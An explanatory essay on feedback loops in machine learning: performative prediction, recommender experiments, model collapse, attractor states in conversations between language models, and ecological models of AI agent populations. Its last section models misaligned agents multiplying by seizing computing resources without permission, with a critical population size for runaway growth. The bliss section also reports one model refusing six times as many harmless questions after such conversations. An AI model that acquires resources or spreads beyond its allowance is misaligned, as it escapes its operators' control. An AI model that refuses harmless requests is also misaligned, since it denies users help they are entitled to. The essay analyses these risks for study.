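*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a condition under which repeated retraining stops changing a model. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome being predicted. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the data that appear once people are using that model. The loss ℓ is the penalty for errors. Each retraining finds the best parameters for the data that the previous model produced:

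θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on its own data returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters. The curvature γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss bends around its minimum. When γ is large, the best parameters move less as the data shift. The smoothness constant β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio is an upper limit on the loop gain.

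One example from their proof, given here with an invented shop and numbers, can be worked by hand. The shop forecasts a product's monthly sales, in thousands. The product would sell 1 thousand if the forecast were 0, and each extra thousand in the forecast leads the shop to promote it enough to sell ε thousand more. The model is a single number, the forecast θ. The loss is the squared error, for which γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1. Retraining sets the new forecast to the latest sales, 1 + εθ.

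| Retrainings | Forecast if ε = 0.5 | Forecast if ε = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 8.13 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 13.19 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 113.33 |

When ε is 0.5, the forecast approaches 2,000, which produces sales of 2,000. When ε is 1.5, the forecast grows until the shop runs out of customers, a limit the formula does not include.

Retraining can also fail by oscillating between predictions. Suppose an app predicts how congested a road will be, from 0 to 1, and drivers avoid the road if the forecast is at least one half and crowd onto it otherwise. A forecast of 1 empties the road, so the retrained app predicts 0, which fills it again, and no forecast is stable. Perdomo and colleagues ran a simulation based on real credit records, in which loan applicants adjusted their details to look safer. Retraining settled near the best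 possible model when applicants reacted weakly, but oscillated when they reacted strongly.

The condition guarantees that retraining converges, but retraining may also converge without it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the guarantee disappears if any one of the assumptions about sensitivity, curvature and smoothness fails. Neural networks generally don't satisfy the curvature assumption, so the theorem doesn't directly cover large recommenders or language models. To estimate ε on a real platform, researchers would also need much of the data that Pedreschi and colleagues say is missing.

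Data that don't react to the model make convergence easier. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if at least a share α of the data don't react, the ceiling on the gain falls to (1 − α)εβ/γ. If 40% of the shop's data come from branches that ignore the forecast and always sell 1, the gain is 0.9 even with ε at 1.5, and the forecast settles at 10.

A stable model can still be a bad one. The bank's model may be stable and accurate partly because its high interest rates cause the defaults it predicts. Minimising prediction error can make this worse, as another example from Perdomo and colleagues shows, here with invented numbers. Suppose two groups have a 60% and a 40% chance of some outcome, and the model's scores push these chances further apart. Under the stable model, the chances are about 64% and 36%. Under the model with the lowest error, they are 67.5% and 32.5%, because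 people are easier to predict when their chances are further from 50%. So a company that understood the feedback loop perfectly and cared only about accuracy would push the groups' chances further apart than one that simply kept retraining its model.

### Filter bubbles in experiments

The best-known fear about recommender loops is the filter bubble, in which a platform shows people more of what they already agree with and their views narrow or harden as a result. In a stronger version, the rabbit hole, the recommendations become more extreme over time. Both require recommendations to change what people watch, what they watch to change their views, and their new views to change what they choose next. The shop experiments described earlier concern only what people consume, and consuming a narrower range of things need not make people's opinions more extreme.

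*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 8,883 participants, on whether video recommendations change people's views. The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos and recommendations on gun control and the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants watched an assigned video and then repeatedly chose from four recommendations, for up to five videos in all. A slanted algorithm mostly offered videos from the same side as the last one watched, while a balanced algorithm offered two from each side. The fourth experiment tested for a "rabbit hole" effect by assigning people to video sequences of constant or increasing extremity.

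The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. The assigned first video did affect moderates' attitudes, which suggests that the surveys could detect at least some persuasion.

Participants in the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* watched for only 23 minutes on average. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), adds that academic experiments of a feasible size cannot detect very small effects. The site also never retrained its recommender on what participants watched, so the experiment tested a loop within one session, not the slower loop of coevolution.

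Experiments on real platforms have run for longer, with mixed results. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users for three months. As Clementson (2026) recounts in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, the changes altered what people saw but did not measurably affect several political attitudes.

Germain Gauthier and colleagues did find a change in a newer experiment on X, published in *Nature* in February 2026. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. According to The News Minute's *A few weeks of X's algorithm can make you more right-wing*, users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour and 7.4 points less likely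 to view Ukraine's president positively.

This is evidence that a feed can shift opinions, but it doesn't fit the filter-bubble theory well. A bubble should push left-wing and right-wing users apart, but the reported average shift was to the right, and the algorithm showed more right-leaning content than the chronological feed did. La Nación's *Algoritmo de X (antes Twitter) promueve contenido conservador* reports that the team found no significant effect on party identity or affective polarisation (hostility towards the other side).

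Users who switched the algorithm off showed no comparable shift back. We Demain's *Algorithme de X* reports the researchers' explanation that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose accounts stayed in their chronological feeds afterwards. In dynamical systems terms, the list of followed accounts is a state variable that preserves the algorithm's past influence.

Ranking can affect hostility too. In a 2025 experiment that The News Minute also describes, researchers re-ranked X feeds to show fewer posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. People's feelings towards their political opponents changed by more than two points on a 100-point scale, which the researchers compared to about three years of ordinary change.

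### Why simulations and experiments can disagree

Simulated recommender loops often produce strong narrowing. In one theoretical study that Pedreschi and colleagues review, a perfectly accurate recommender quickly narrows its users' interests, though random choices and a larger catalogue slow the narrowing. Simulations and experiments disagree partly because they can measure different outcomes, such as the variety of items in a simulation and political opinions in an experiment. But even when both measure the same thing, their results can differ for good reasons.

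A simulation has to assume how seeing something changes a person's taste, and if the assumed effect is strong enough, narrowing is almost inevitable. Experiments measure that effect, and for political attitudes it has often been too small to detect. I would trust the experiments more on this point. But a simulation can run for hundreds of rounds, and an effect that looks negligible in one session might matter over years.

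Experiments also leave out part of the feedback loop. A few thousand participants hardly affect the data a large platform uses to retrain its algorithm, and they read posts by the same authors as everyone else. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) notes that it is difficult to stop users in the control and treatment groups from interacting. The algorithm may also have already influenced the control group, since 76% of the participants in the X experiment were using the algorithmic feed before the experiment began.

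The shared supply of posts matters most if ranking changes what people write. Clementson argues that it does, because users learn what will spread from which messages the feed rewards. In a hypothetical example, 30% of a platform's posts are angry before it introduces ranking. Users learn that anger gets attention, and the share rises to 50%. Researchers then give some users a chronological feed, in which 50% of posts are angry, while others keep the ranked feed, in which 55% are. The experiment measures an effect of 5 percentage points, although ranking has raised the share of angry posts in the ranked feed by 25 points, from 30% to 55%.

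Clementson's article is a commentary that proposes a mechanism without measuring it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises the same possibility about the Facebook and Instagram study. In its own experiment, readers thought better of their own political side and worse of the other after reading tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement algorithm than after reading tweets from the chronological feed. The experiment measured reactions to individual tweets, and it is unknown whether these add up to lasting attitudes, let alone a lock-in of beliefs across society.

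The 2024 survey proposes combining the strengths of both methods in "quasi-simulations", which put real data or real recommenders inside a simulation. These quasi-simulations would still need a rule, based on measurements, for how people respond.

### Model collapse

People post text and images made by generative models on the web, and developers collect web data to train later models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term *model collapse* in 2023 for the damage this might do, and their 2024 paper in *Nature* made the idea widely known. They trained a series of models, each on a fixed number of samples from the one before. As *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their account, rare cases disappear first, and later the output shrinks to a narrow range that no longer resembles the original data.

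Chance alone can make rare cases disappear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a word makes up one in 1,000 words of human text. The first model learns word frequencies from a sample of 1,000 words of that text, and each later model learns them from 1,000 words of the previous model's output. The first sample has a 37% chance of missing the word. A model that has never seen the word never produces it, so no later model can recover it. By the tenth model, the chance that the word is gone is about 84%. Small animal populations lose rare gene variants in a similar way.

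This depends on throwing the old data away. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new synthetic data (data that a model generated) to everything collected before. They analysed linear regression, where the mathematics is exact. The first model fits a line to T real data points that contain random noise. It then generates T new points with fresh noise, the next model learns from them, and so on. If the first model's error on real data is E, the error of the nth model is

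- n · E if each new dataset replaces the old one
- (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · E if the data accumulate

When new data replaces the old, each generation adds its full noise to the errors from earlier generations. When data accumulates, the nth batch is only 1/n of the total, so its noise moves the fitted line by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much squared error. These additions shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the squared error added by the first batch.

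Perhaps accumulation helps only because the later models have more data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore also considered replacing the old data with an ever larger synthetic dataset, which changes 1/n² to 1/n. The formulas give these errors, as multiples of the first model's:

| Model | Replace | Replace with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
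| 10th | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The often-quoted figures of 10-fold and 1.55-fold are correct for the tenth model, counting the one trained on real data as the first. More data slows the growth in error, but the growth stops only if the real data are kept. The real data can be a small share of the training data, and make up 1% of what the 100th model learns from.

Experiments with neural networks gave mostly similar results. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written even the "real" stories. Test error rose when newly generated data replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when the new data was added to it. For image models, error rose even when data accumulated, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the faces they generated lost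 details such as glasses.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that mixing in real data generally does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. According to *Context Collapse*, as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

Much of this conflict comes from different definitions of "collapse". For Gerstgrasser and colleagues, it means error that grows without limit over generations. *Strong Model Collapse* instead measures it by comparing a model trained on mixed data with one trained on the same amount of real data. The regression example shows how both can be right. If all ten batches had been real, the tenth model's error would have been about a tenth of the first model's. With accumulated synthetic data, it is 1.55 times the first model's, which is bounded but about fifteen times as high as with all real data. *Position: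 Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) likewise argues that researchers define the term in several different ways.

Later work has narrowed the dispute but not ended it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, but also that some models collapse severely even when the data accumulate. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that pure replacement makes collapse unavoidable in a Gaussian model, however large the samples, and that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. Researchers broadly agree that replacement is harmful. How much harm a mix of real and synthetic data does depends on the model, on how far the synthetic data differ from the real data, and on whether the baseline is the previous generation or an ideal supply of human data.

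Accumulating data seems closer to what developers do. Meta trained its first three Llama models on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and developers have little reason to delete human writing they already hold. This makes runaway collapse unlikely, but a model could still be worse than if it had been trained on more human text.

These studies almost entirely leave out the role of people. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list human filtering of synthetic data and the arrival of new real data as questions for future work. People who post only a model's best answers would improve the synthetic data, while people who post whatever gets attention could distort it. New human writing may also be influenced by models. If writers pick up habits from the models they use, even text written entirely by people will partly reflect earlier models, and less of the data will be unaffected by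 them.

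## Do conversations between language models settle into recurring patterns?

When two copies of a language model talk to each other, each copy's output becomes the other's input. This loop needs no person and no retraining, so researchers can run it hundreds of times and compare the conversations. Many of them end in much the same way. Researchers often call such endings attractors, but a system must also return to an attractor after a small disturbance.

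### The "spiritual bliss" conversations

In May 2025, Anthropic reported a recurring pattern in the system card (a public report on a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4. The company connected two copies of the model and told them little more than "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other effusively, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

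Anthropic also counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, 96 times on average, and "eternal" in 99.5%, 54 times on average. Emoji use varied much more. A spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5% of the conversations, and one atypical conversation contained 2,725 of them, about nine-tenths of the total across all 200.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, apply the 90% figure to the whole progression from philosophy to symbols. Anthropic gives that figure only for conversations turning to the topic of consciousness, and says "most" for the cosmic themes.

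The pattern also depended on the set-up. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically with thanks and without spiritual content. But the pattern appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role. One test began with plans for a hidden network of servers and ended with the Japanese characters for "one", "nothing" and "emptiness".

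### Turning a conversation into a path

To compare many conversations, researchers use an embedding model, a program that turns each message into a fixed-length list of numbers, often 384 of them, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. If the numbers serve as coordinates, each message is a point and the conversation is a path, or *trajectory*, between points. The trajectory of a conversation that settled down would stay in a small region instead of moving to new ones as the subject changed.

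The full state of the system includes the whole transcript, though, not just the position of the latest message. A chatbot's reply depends on all of the transcript, so two conversations can pass through the same point and then diverge. Only a summary of the transcript, such as the position of the recent messages, can settle, because the transcript itself grows with every turn and never returns to an earlier state.

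### Paraphrases that alternate

This difficulty disappears if the model sees only the latest text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. If P stands for one round of paraphrasing and Tₙ for the text after n rounds, then

Tₙ₊₁ = P(Tₙ)

and the text is the whole state. A sentence has a huge number of possible paraphrases, but the models soon alternated between two similar sets of wordings. In one run, GPT-4o-mini described the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, as a "safeguard" to "prevent" a majority from "dominating" the minority. The next paraphrase made it a "protection" to "stop" the majority from "overpowering" the minority, and the one after that went back to the first three words.

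To measure this, the team used the edit distance d, which is roughly the share of characters someone would have to change to turn one text into the other. Their score for M rounds is

τ = 1 − the average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂) for i from 3 to M

so τ is 1 if every text is identical to the one two rounds earlier. On English sentences, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama3-70B scored 0.60. A text that had stopped changing altogether would also score 1, so τ alone can't show a cycle. Better evidence comes from comparing every round with every other. The even-numbered rounds resembled one another, as did the odd-numbered ones, while neighbouring rounds differed.

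Some repetition was bound to occur. If P always gave the same output for the same input, and the number of valid paraphrases were finite, the loop would eventually return to an earlier text and repeat everything that followed it. This does not explain why the cycle is so short and starts so soon.

Wang and colleagues point to self-reinforcement as an explanation. A model favours certain wordings, so its likeliest rewording of A may be B and its likeliest rewording of B may be A. Consistent with this, consecutive texts became easier to predict from each other over the rounds. The procedure probably contributed too, because the program kept only the most probable of the ten candidates generated in each round, which removes much of the randomness of ordinary use. However, the team reports that the pattern persisted when they added randomness.

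The cycle also persisted when the team switched at random among four prompts or alternated among four models, so it does not come from the quirks of a single model. It appeared in related tasks too, such as polishing a text or making it more formal, with scores from 0.65 to 0.87. Translation scored highest, but that task alternates between two languages by design.

These tasks all ask for a new version of the same content, which limits how much the text can change. Ko and Geiping report that *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2026) extended the work to prompts that ask for negation, and found that the prompt's design strongly influenced whether the loop converged or wandered. An attractor in such a loop therefore depends on both the model and the prompt.

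### Debates between different models

Ko and Geiping studied debates, in which the text can vary more. In each debate, one model supported a position and the other opposed it over 20 turns. The 20 topics included zoos, the death penalty and the corporate tax rate. Some debates paired two copies of the same model and others paired different models. The researchers subtracted the average coordinates for each topic from those of its messages, because debates about zoos and about tax would otherwise lie far apart whichever models took part.

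The results for mixed pairs cover the seven models mentioned in the abstract. The results for debates between copies of the same model also include an eighth, Claude Opus 4.5, which took part only in 10-turn debates with itself.

In the debates between copies, the models' paths started close together and then separated. Ko and Geiping measured how distinct the endings were with a basin separation score:

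S(A) = (average squared distance from model A's endings to those of the nearest other model) / (average squared distance of A's endings from their own centre)

The table gives this score and a second measure, which divides the spread of each model's final messages across topics by the spread of the first messages. A ratio below 1 means that debates on different topics became more similar.

| Model | Basin separation score | Final spread ÷ first spread |
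| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus (10 turns) | 1.84 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.51 |

Ko and Geiping interpret any score above 1 as a sign of separation. But the score cannot fall below 1. If W(A) and W(B) are the two models' own spreads and D is the distance between their centres, the top of the fraction equals W(A) + W(B) + D², and therefore

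S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + D²)/W(A)

Four of the eight models score below 2, which is what two models would score if their endings had the same centre and the same spread. In the clearest case, the centre of Nemotron's endings is about 0.34 from the centre of Gemini Flash's, while Nemotron's endings typically lie about 0.61 from their own centre.

The endings could still differ consistently, since two widely scattered groups can be distinct in a few of 384 dimensions. A separate test suggests that they do, but only slightly. It used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, with values near 0 meaning that groups overlap. The score was 0.066 when the researchers grouped endings by model and −0.032 when they grouped them by topic. Shuffling the labels showed that the score for models was very unlikely to be due to chance.

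Two checks provide stronger support. When Ko and Geiping repeated selected debates three times, the endings fell in comparable regions, and when they replaced the two opposing roles with neutral ones, the models still separated. However, the last column of the table counts against the simplest idea of an attractor, because debates on different topics drew closer together for only three of the eight models. The other five had recognisable endings, but these were spread more widely than the openings.

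### Which model pulls the other

Ko and Geiping measured how far each model in a mixed pair moved from its usual ending towards its partner's. As an invented example, suppose endings lie on a line. Model A ends at 0 when debating itself, and model B ends at 10. When they debate each other, A ends at 3 and B at 9. A has moved 0.3 of the way to B's usual ending and B has moved 0.1 of the way to A's, so B dominates by 0.2. The gap between them has shrunk from 10 to 6, a contraction of 40%.

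In the real debates, contraction averaged 23.6% over 17 pairings, ranging from 68.0% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, with an average pull of 0.27 towards its partners. It dominated all five partners, though its small lead over Qwen 3.5 could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, but its only partner was GPT-4o mini, which is too little evidence to tell whether it is easily moved in general.

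The influence was visible in the models' style. Another language model rated every message for traits such as flattery and agreement. Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more with Haiku than with copies of themselves. Opinions were less predictable. Some models moved towards neutral positions, GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it, and Grok held an extreme position throughout. In Grok's debates, the two sides' messages could grow similar while their positions stayed apart, so similar messages don't necessarily show that two models agree.

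### Newer models and the bliss pattern

Unlike Anthropic's original conversations, the debates gave the models a topic. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) studied open-ended conversation again, using seven other models, most of them newer than Claude Opus 4. Each model held five conversations of 60 messages with a copy of itself, starting from "Hello!". Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the transcripts into six phases, and the last two counted as spiritual bliss.

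Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached these phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. The pattern therefore appears in models from several companies, including Anthropic, but not in all of Anthropic's models. The study used its most advanced models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, only in its other experiments.

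Conversations can also become repetitive without becoming mystical. In one conversation, two copies of Grok 4.3 kept writing about an invented court case, and message after message began "Let's stay inside the flood docket". In another, two copies of GPT-4.1 nano ended up offering each other help with a PDF.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues then tested whether the conversations affected safety. They placed each finished conversation in the model's input, followed by one of 300 harmful requests about subjects such as chemistry and biology. The share of safe responses rose substantially for Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, modestly for Grok and marginally for GPT-4.1 nano. It was already near 100% for the two Claude models.

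Safety therefore rose more after bliss conversations, but this mostly compares Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek with Grok and GPT-4.1 nano, so the researchers are cautious about attributing the difference to bliss. A conversation about arithmetic also reduced harmful answers from DeepSeek, so a long, calm conversation may be enough.

A model can also score better on harmful requests by refusing more requests of every kind. After the conversations, Gemini and DeepSeek did not refuse more harmless questions than before, but Grok refused about six times as many.

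### Are these attractors in the strict sense?

Similar endings are some evidence of an attractor, but researchers would also have to start conversations in many different ways, disturb some that had settled, and check that these returned to the same pattern. They would need undisturbed conversations for comparison, because language models choose words partly at random.

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured how much difference this randomness makes. The study is a single-author preprint that mainly uses gpt-4o-mini, an old, small model. Kaplanski ran pairs of 30-step loops from the same prompt and used a program to sort the endings into clusters. In the main setting, where each new output is added to a growing transcript, two undisturbed runs ended in different clusters about 35% of the time.

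That is a high baseline. If each prompt led to two clusters, a split of about 77% to 23% would produce it. So if an experiment disturbs conversations and half of them end differently, the disturbance has raised the rate by only 15 percentage points. Basins of attraction are also probabilistic, because one starting point can lead to several endings.

The same problem affects the pull between models. If two models behave identically and neither influences the other, every ending is a random draw from one distribution. A new ending is then equally likely to be nearer to either model's usual ending, so the average pull is 0.5 even without any influence. Ko and Geiping correct their measure of sideways movement for ordinary variation but report no such correction for the pull. Their contraction figures are more reliable, because two identical models would show no contraction on average. The finding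 that Haiku moved less than its partners is also more reliable.

Kaplanski also found that whether a change persists depends on how much history the loop keeps. After disturbances of the same size, about 36% of runs left their original cluster and were still outside it at the end when the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters, compared with about half when it kept the full history. With the shorter history, the disturbance soon drops out of the model's input. Stability therefore depends on the memory as well as the model, so the same model could appear stable in one product and unstable in another.

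The results also depend on how long the loops run. One apparent difference in persistence shrank by 73% when Kaplanski continued the loops for another 50 steps. Kaplanski describes the clusters as practical measurements, not as proof of attractors in the classical sense.

The paraphrase cycles meet these standards best. The text is the whole state, and the cycles arise from many different starting sentences and persist when the prompt or model changes. However, changing the prompt or model alters the rule that produces each new text, rather than the text itself, so it is not quite the kind of disturbance the definition describes.

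Spiritual bliss meets some of the conditions, since several models reach it repeatedly and stay there until the conversation stops. But neither Anthropic nor Lopez-Sola and colleagues disturbed a settled conversation to see whether it came back. Lopez-Sola and colleagues plotted how fast conversations moved through the phases and found that movement nearly stopped in the last two, which they compare to a stable state. However, the sixth phase is the top of their scale, so the scale can't show any further upward movement once a conversation reaches it.

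They also found that, under the same instructions, all five of DeepSeek's conversations that began with "Hello!" reached bliss, while none of the three that began with an arithmetic problem did. If the opening made no difference, the chance that all three failures would fall in the arithmetic group would be 1 in 56. Two other conversations, in which DeepSeek played a tax accountant or a tax evader, did not reach bliss either. These results cast some doubt on the researchers' suggestion that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue and not a particular model or prompt, because three of their seven models mostly missed it and changing one message kept DeepSeek out of it.

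### Possible causes

The simplest explanation is that small biases grow. In *Claude Finds God*, Jake Eaton's interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, Eaton describes the two copies as converging in "some sort of feedback loop". Ko and Geiping cite an essay by Scott Alexander, which proposes that each copy reflects its partner's positive tone in a slightly stronger form and that these increases add up. In the terms used earlier for people and chatbots, the loop gain is high enough to turn slight friendliness into rapture.

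The debates partly fit this idea. Between the first and last few turns, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 to 0.69 and the score for positive tone rose from 0.16 to 0.48, even though the models were told to take opposite sides. But when Ko and Geiping removed the opposing roles, each model's opinion levelled off rather than becoming ever more extreme. If amplification is occurring, it seems to affect tone more than opinion.

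Another explanation starts from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that continues text into a helpful assistant. Ko and Geiping describe an argument, drawn from several writers, that this training only partly specifies the assistant's character, so without a human to respond to, the model shows whatever traits the training reinforced most. This would explain why endings differ between models, but not, on its own, why models from four companies reach such similar endings. Shared training data or similar training methods could explain the similarity.

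The format of the conversation may also be responsible. Anthropic's copies had no task and usually no way to stop, and those that could stop typically did so before the spiritual phase. Models may produce some of the silence and repeated thanks only because the program requires another turn after the conversation is over. The results from the arithmetic openings also suggest that the format matters, but those openings were both more specific and less friendly than "Hello!", so the results can't show whether the format or an increasingly friendly tone was responsible.

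An experiment could separate the causes by varying three things independently. It would need a model available both before and after post-training. Both versions would have to receive the conversation as the same plain transcript, because the earlier one has no chat format. Lopez-Sola and colleagues used two such versions of Llama 3.1 70B, but gave them only a questionnaire and a safety test, not conversations.

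Next, to vary tone, a separate program would rewrite each message before passing it on. In half the conversations it would reduce the message's warmth to the level of the first message, and in the other half it would leave the warmth alone. Both halves need rewriting because rewriting can itself create patterns, as the paraphrase loops show. Finally, every conversation would begin with the same friendly greeting, but half would add a concrete task.

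| If the main cause is | Removing the added warmth | Using the version before post-training | Adding a task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of small biases | Bliss disappears | Bliss remains if this version is also biased | Bliss remains |
| The trained character | Bliss remains | Bliss disappears | Bliss remains |
| The open-ended format | Bliss remains | Bliss remains | Bliss disappears |

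The causes may well work together. Post-training could create a friendly bias, the exchange could enlarge it, and the lack of a task could give it time to grow. Bliss would then appear only when all three conditions were present, so the experiment should test every combination and not just one change at a time. It would also need more than five conversations per combination. A difference between four bliss endings and two out of five could easily be chance, but a difference between sixteen and eight out of twenty would be unlikely to arise that way.

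## Can populations of AI agents be modelled like biological populations?

The conversations between language models had a fixed number of participants, two. Companies now run thousands of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) at once, and some agents can start others. The number of agents then becomes a state variable too, and researchers have begun to model it with equations from ecology.

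A model of population growth needs a unit to count, ways for units to join and leave the population, and the resources they live on. A model of natural selection also needs inherited variation, meaning that units differ and new ones resemble the ones they came from.

### What counts as one agent

AI systems are harder to count than rabbits, which each have their own body, because a running system may share its model with thousands of others, split its work among subagents or move to another computer. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) count active systems that can help add further systems. A copy of a model's weights (the numbers set in training) doesn't count until it is running and can help add others. A controller and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one system.

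Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, instead count fixed amounts of computing power, each enough to run one copy of a reference model. Both definitions are workable, but they produce different population counts for the same data centre, so a threshold based on one definition can't be applied to the other. The unit might even include people. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, Rainey and Hochberg speculate that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", much as two microbes once fused into the first complex cell.

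Additions and losses are easier to count, since a log can record when each agent starts and stops. Computing power and money take the place of food. But when a company alone decides how many agents to run, an equation for population growth adds little. Ecological models become useful when agents can start new agents themselves.

AI populations resemble biological ones least in how variation is inherited. Digital copies can be exact, and much of the difference between AI systems comes from developers, who adjust old models, borrow from competitors and sometimes start again. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that borrowing mixes lines of descent and that wholesale redesign replaces the small steps typical of biological evolution. This matters for arguments about selection but not necessarily for growth models, which can omit inheritance.

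### A threshold for growth

Crawley and Tanaka ask when a population of misaligned agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, would grow and when it would die out. Such agents might increase in number by taking over computing resources without permission or by recruiting running systems.

In the model, all N agents make one joint attempt per time interval. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κN agents. Over the same interval the population loses μN agents, as budgets run out or operators shut them down. The expected gain is κN · p(N) and the expected loss is μN, so with time measured in intervals

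dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

The population grows when p(N), the success rate with N agents, is above the break-even rate μ/κ. If the agents worked separately, p would be the same at every N, so a population of ten would grow or shrink at the same percentage rate as a population of ten thousand. Cooperation can make p rise with N.

To work out how fast it rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. Searching one level deeper multiplies the work by B, and they assume that it also multiplies the remaining chance of failure by a constant, e^(−ρ). If N agents do N times the work of one, then

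p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) · (N/N₀)^(−β), with β = ρ/ln B

where p₀ is the success rate of a tested population of size N₀. Crawley and Tanaka call β the collaboration gain (it is not a loop gain). Each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size:

N_crit = N₀ · [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their example, a population of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, the break-even rate is 20% and β is 0.035. Doubling the population to 32 lowers the chance of failure only from 90% to 87.8%. The fraction in brackets is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. Raising it to the power 1/0.035 gives about 28.9, so the critical size is 16 × 28.9, or about 463 agents.

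Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, in which a population declines below a critical size and grows above it because its members benefit from one another. The name comes from Warder Allee, who reported with Edith Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. The critical size is a tipping point, like the 40% in the office that delegates decisions. The office had an attractor on each side of its tipping point, but this model has only one, at zero, so a population above 463 grows without limit.

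Growth just above the threshold is slow. The table uses Crawley and Tanaka's example with invented values of κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, so each success increases the population by half and each interval removes a tenth of it.

| Agents | Chance of success | Expected change per interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 10.0% | −5.0% |
| 100 | 15.6% | −2.2% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +1.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +4.1% |

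By the equation, 1,000 agents would need about 47 intervals to double.

The equation also describes an average, which can mislead when all the agents share one attempt. With the same invented numbers, a success multiplies the population by 1.4 and a failure by 0.9. A typical population then grows in the long run only if more than 23.8% of attempts succeed, which requires about 1,900 agents. Between 463 and 1,900 agents, a typical population shrinks, but the average rises because a few lucky populations become very large. Luck can also lift a population above 463, since 400 agents have a 20% chance of growing to 560 at the first attempt. The boundary between growth and decline is sharper if each interval's gains and losses are small.

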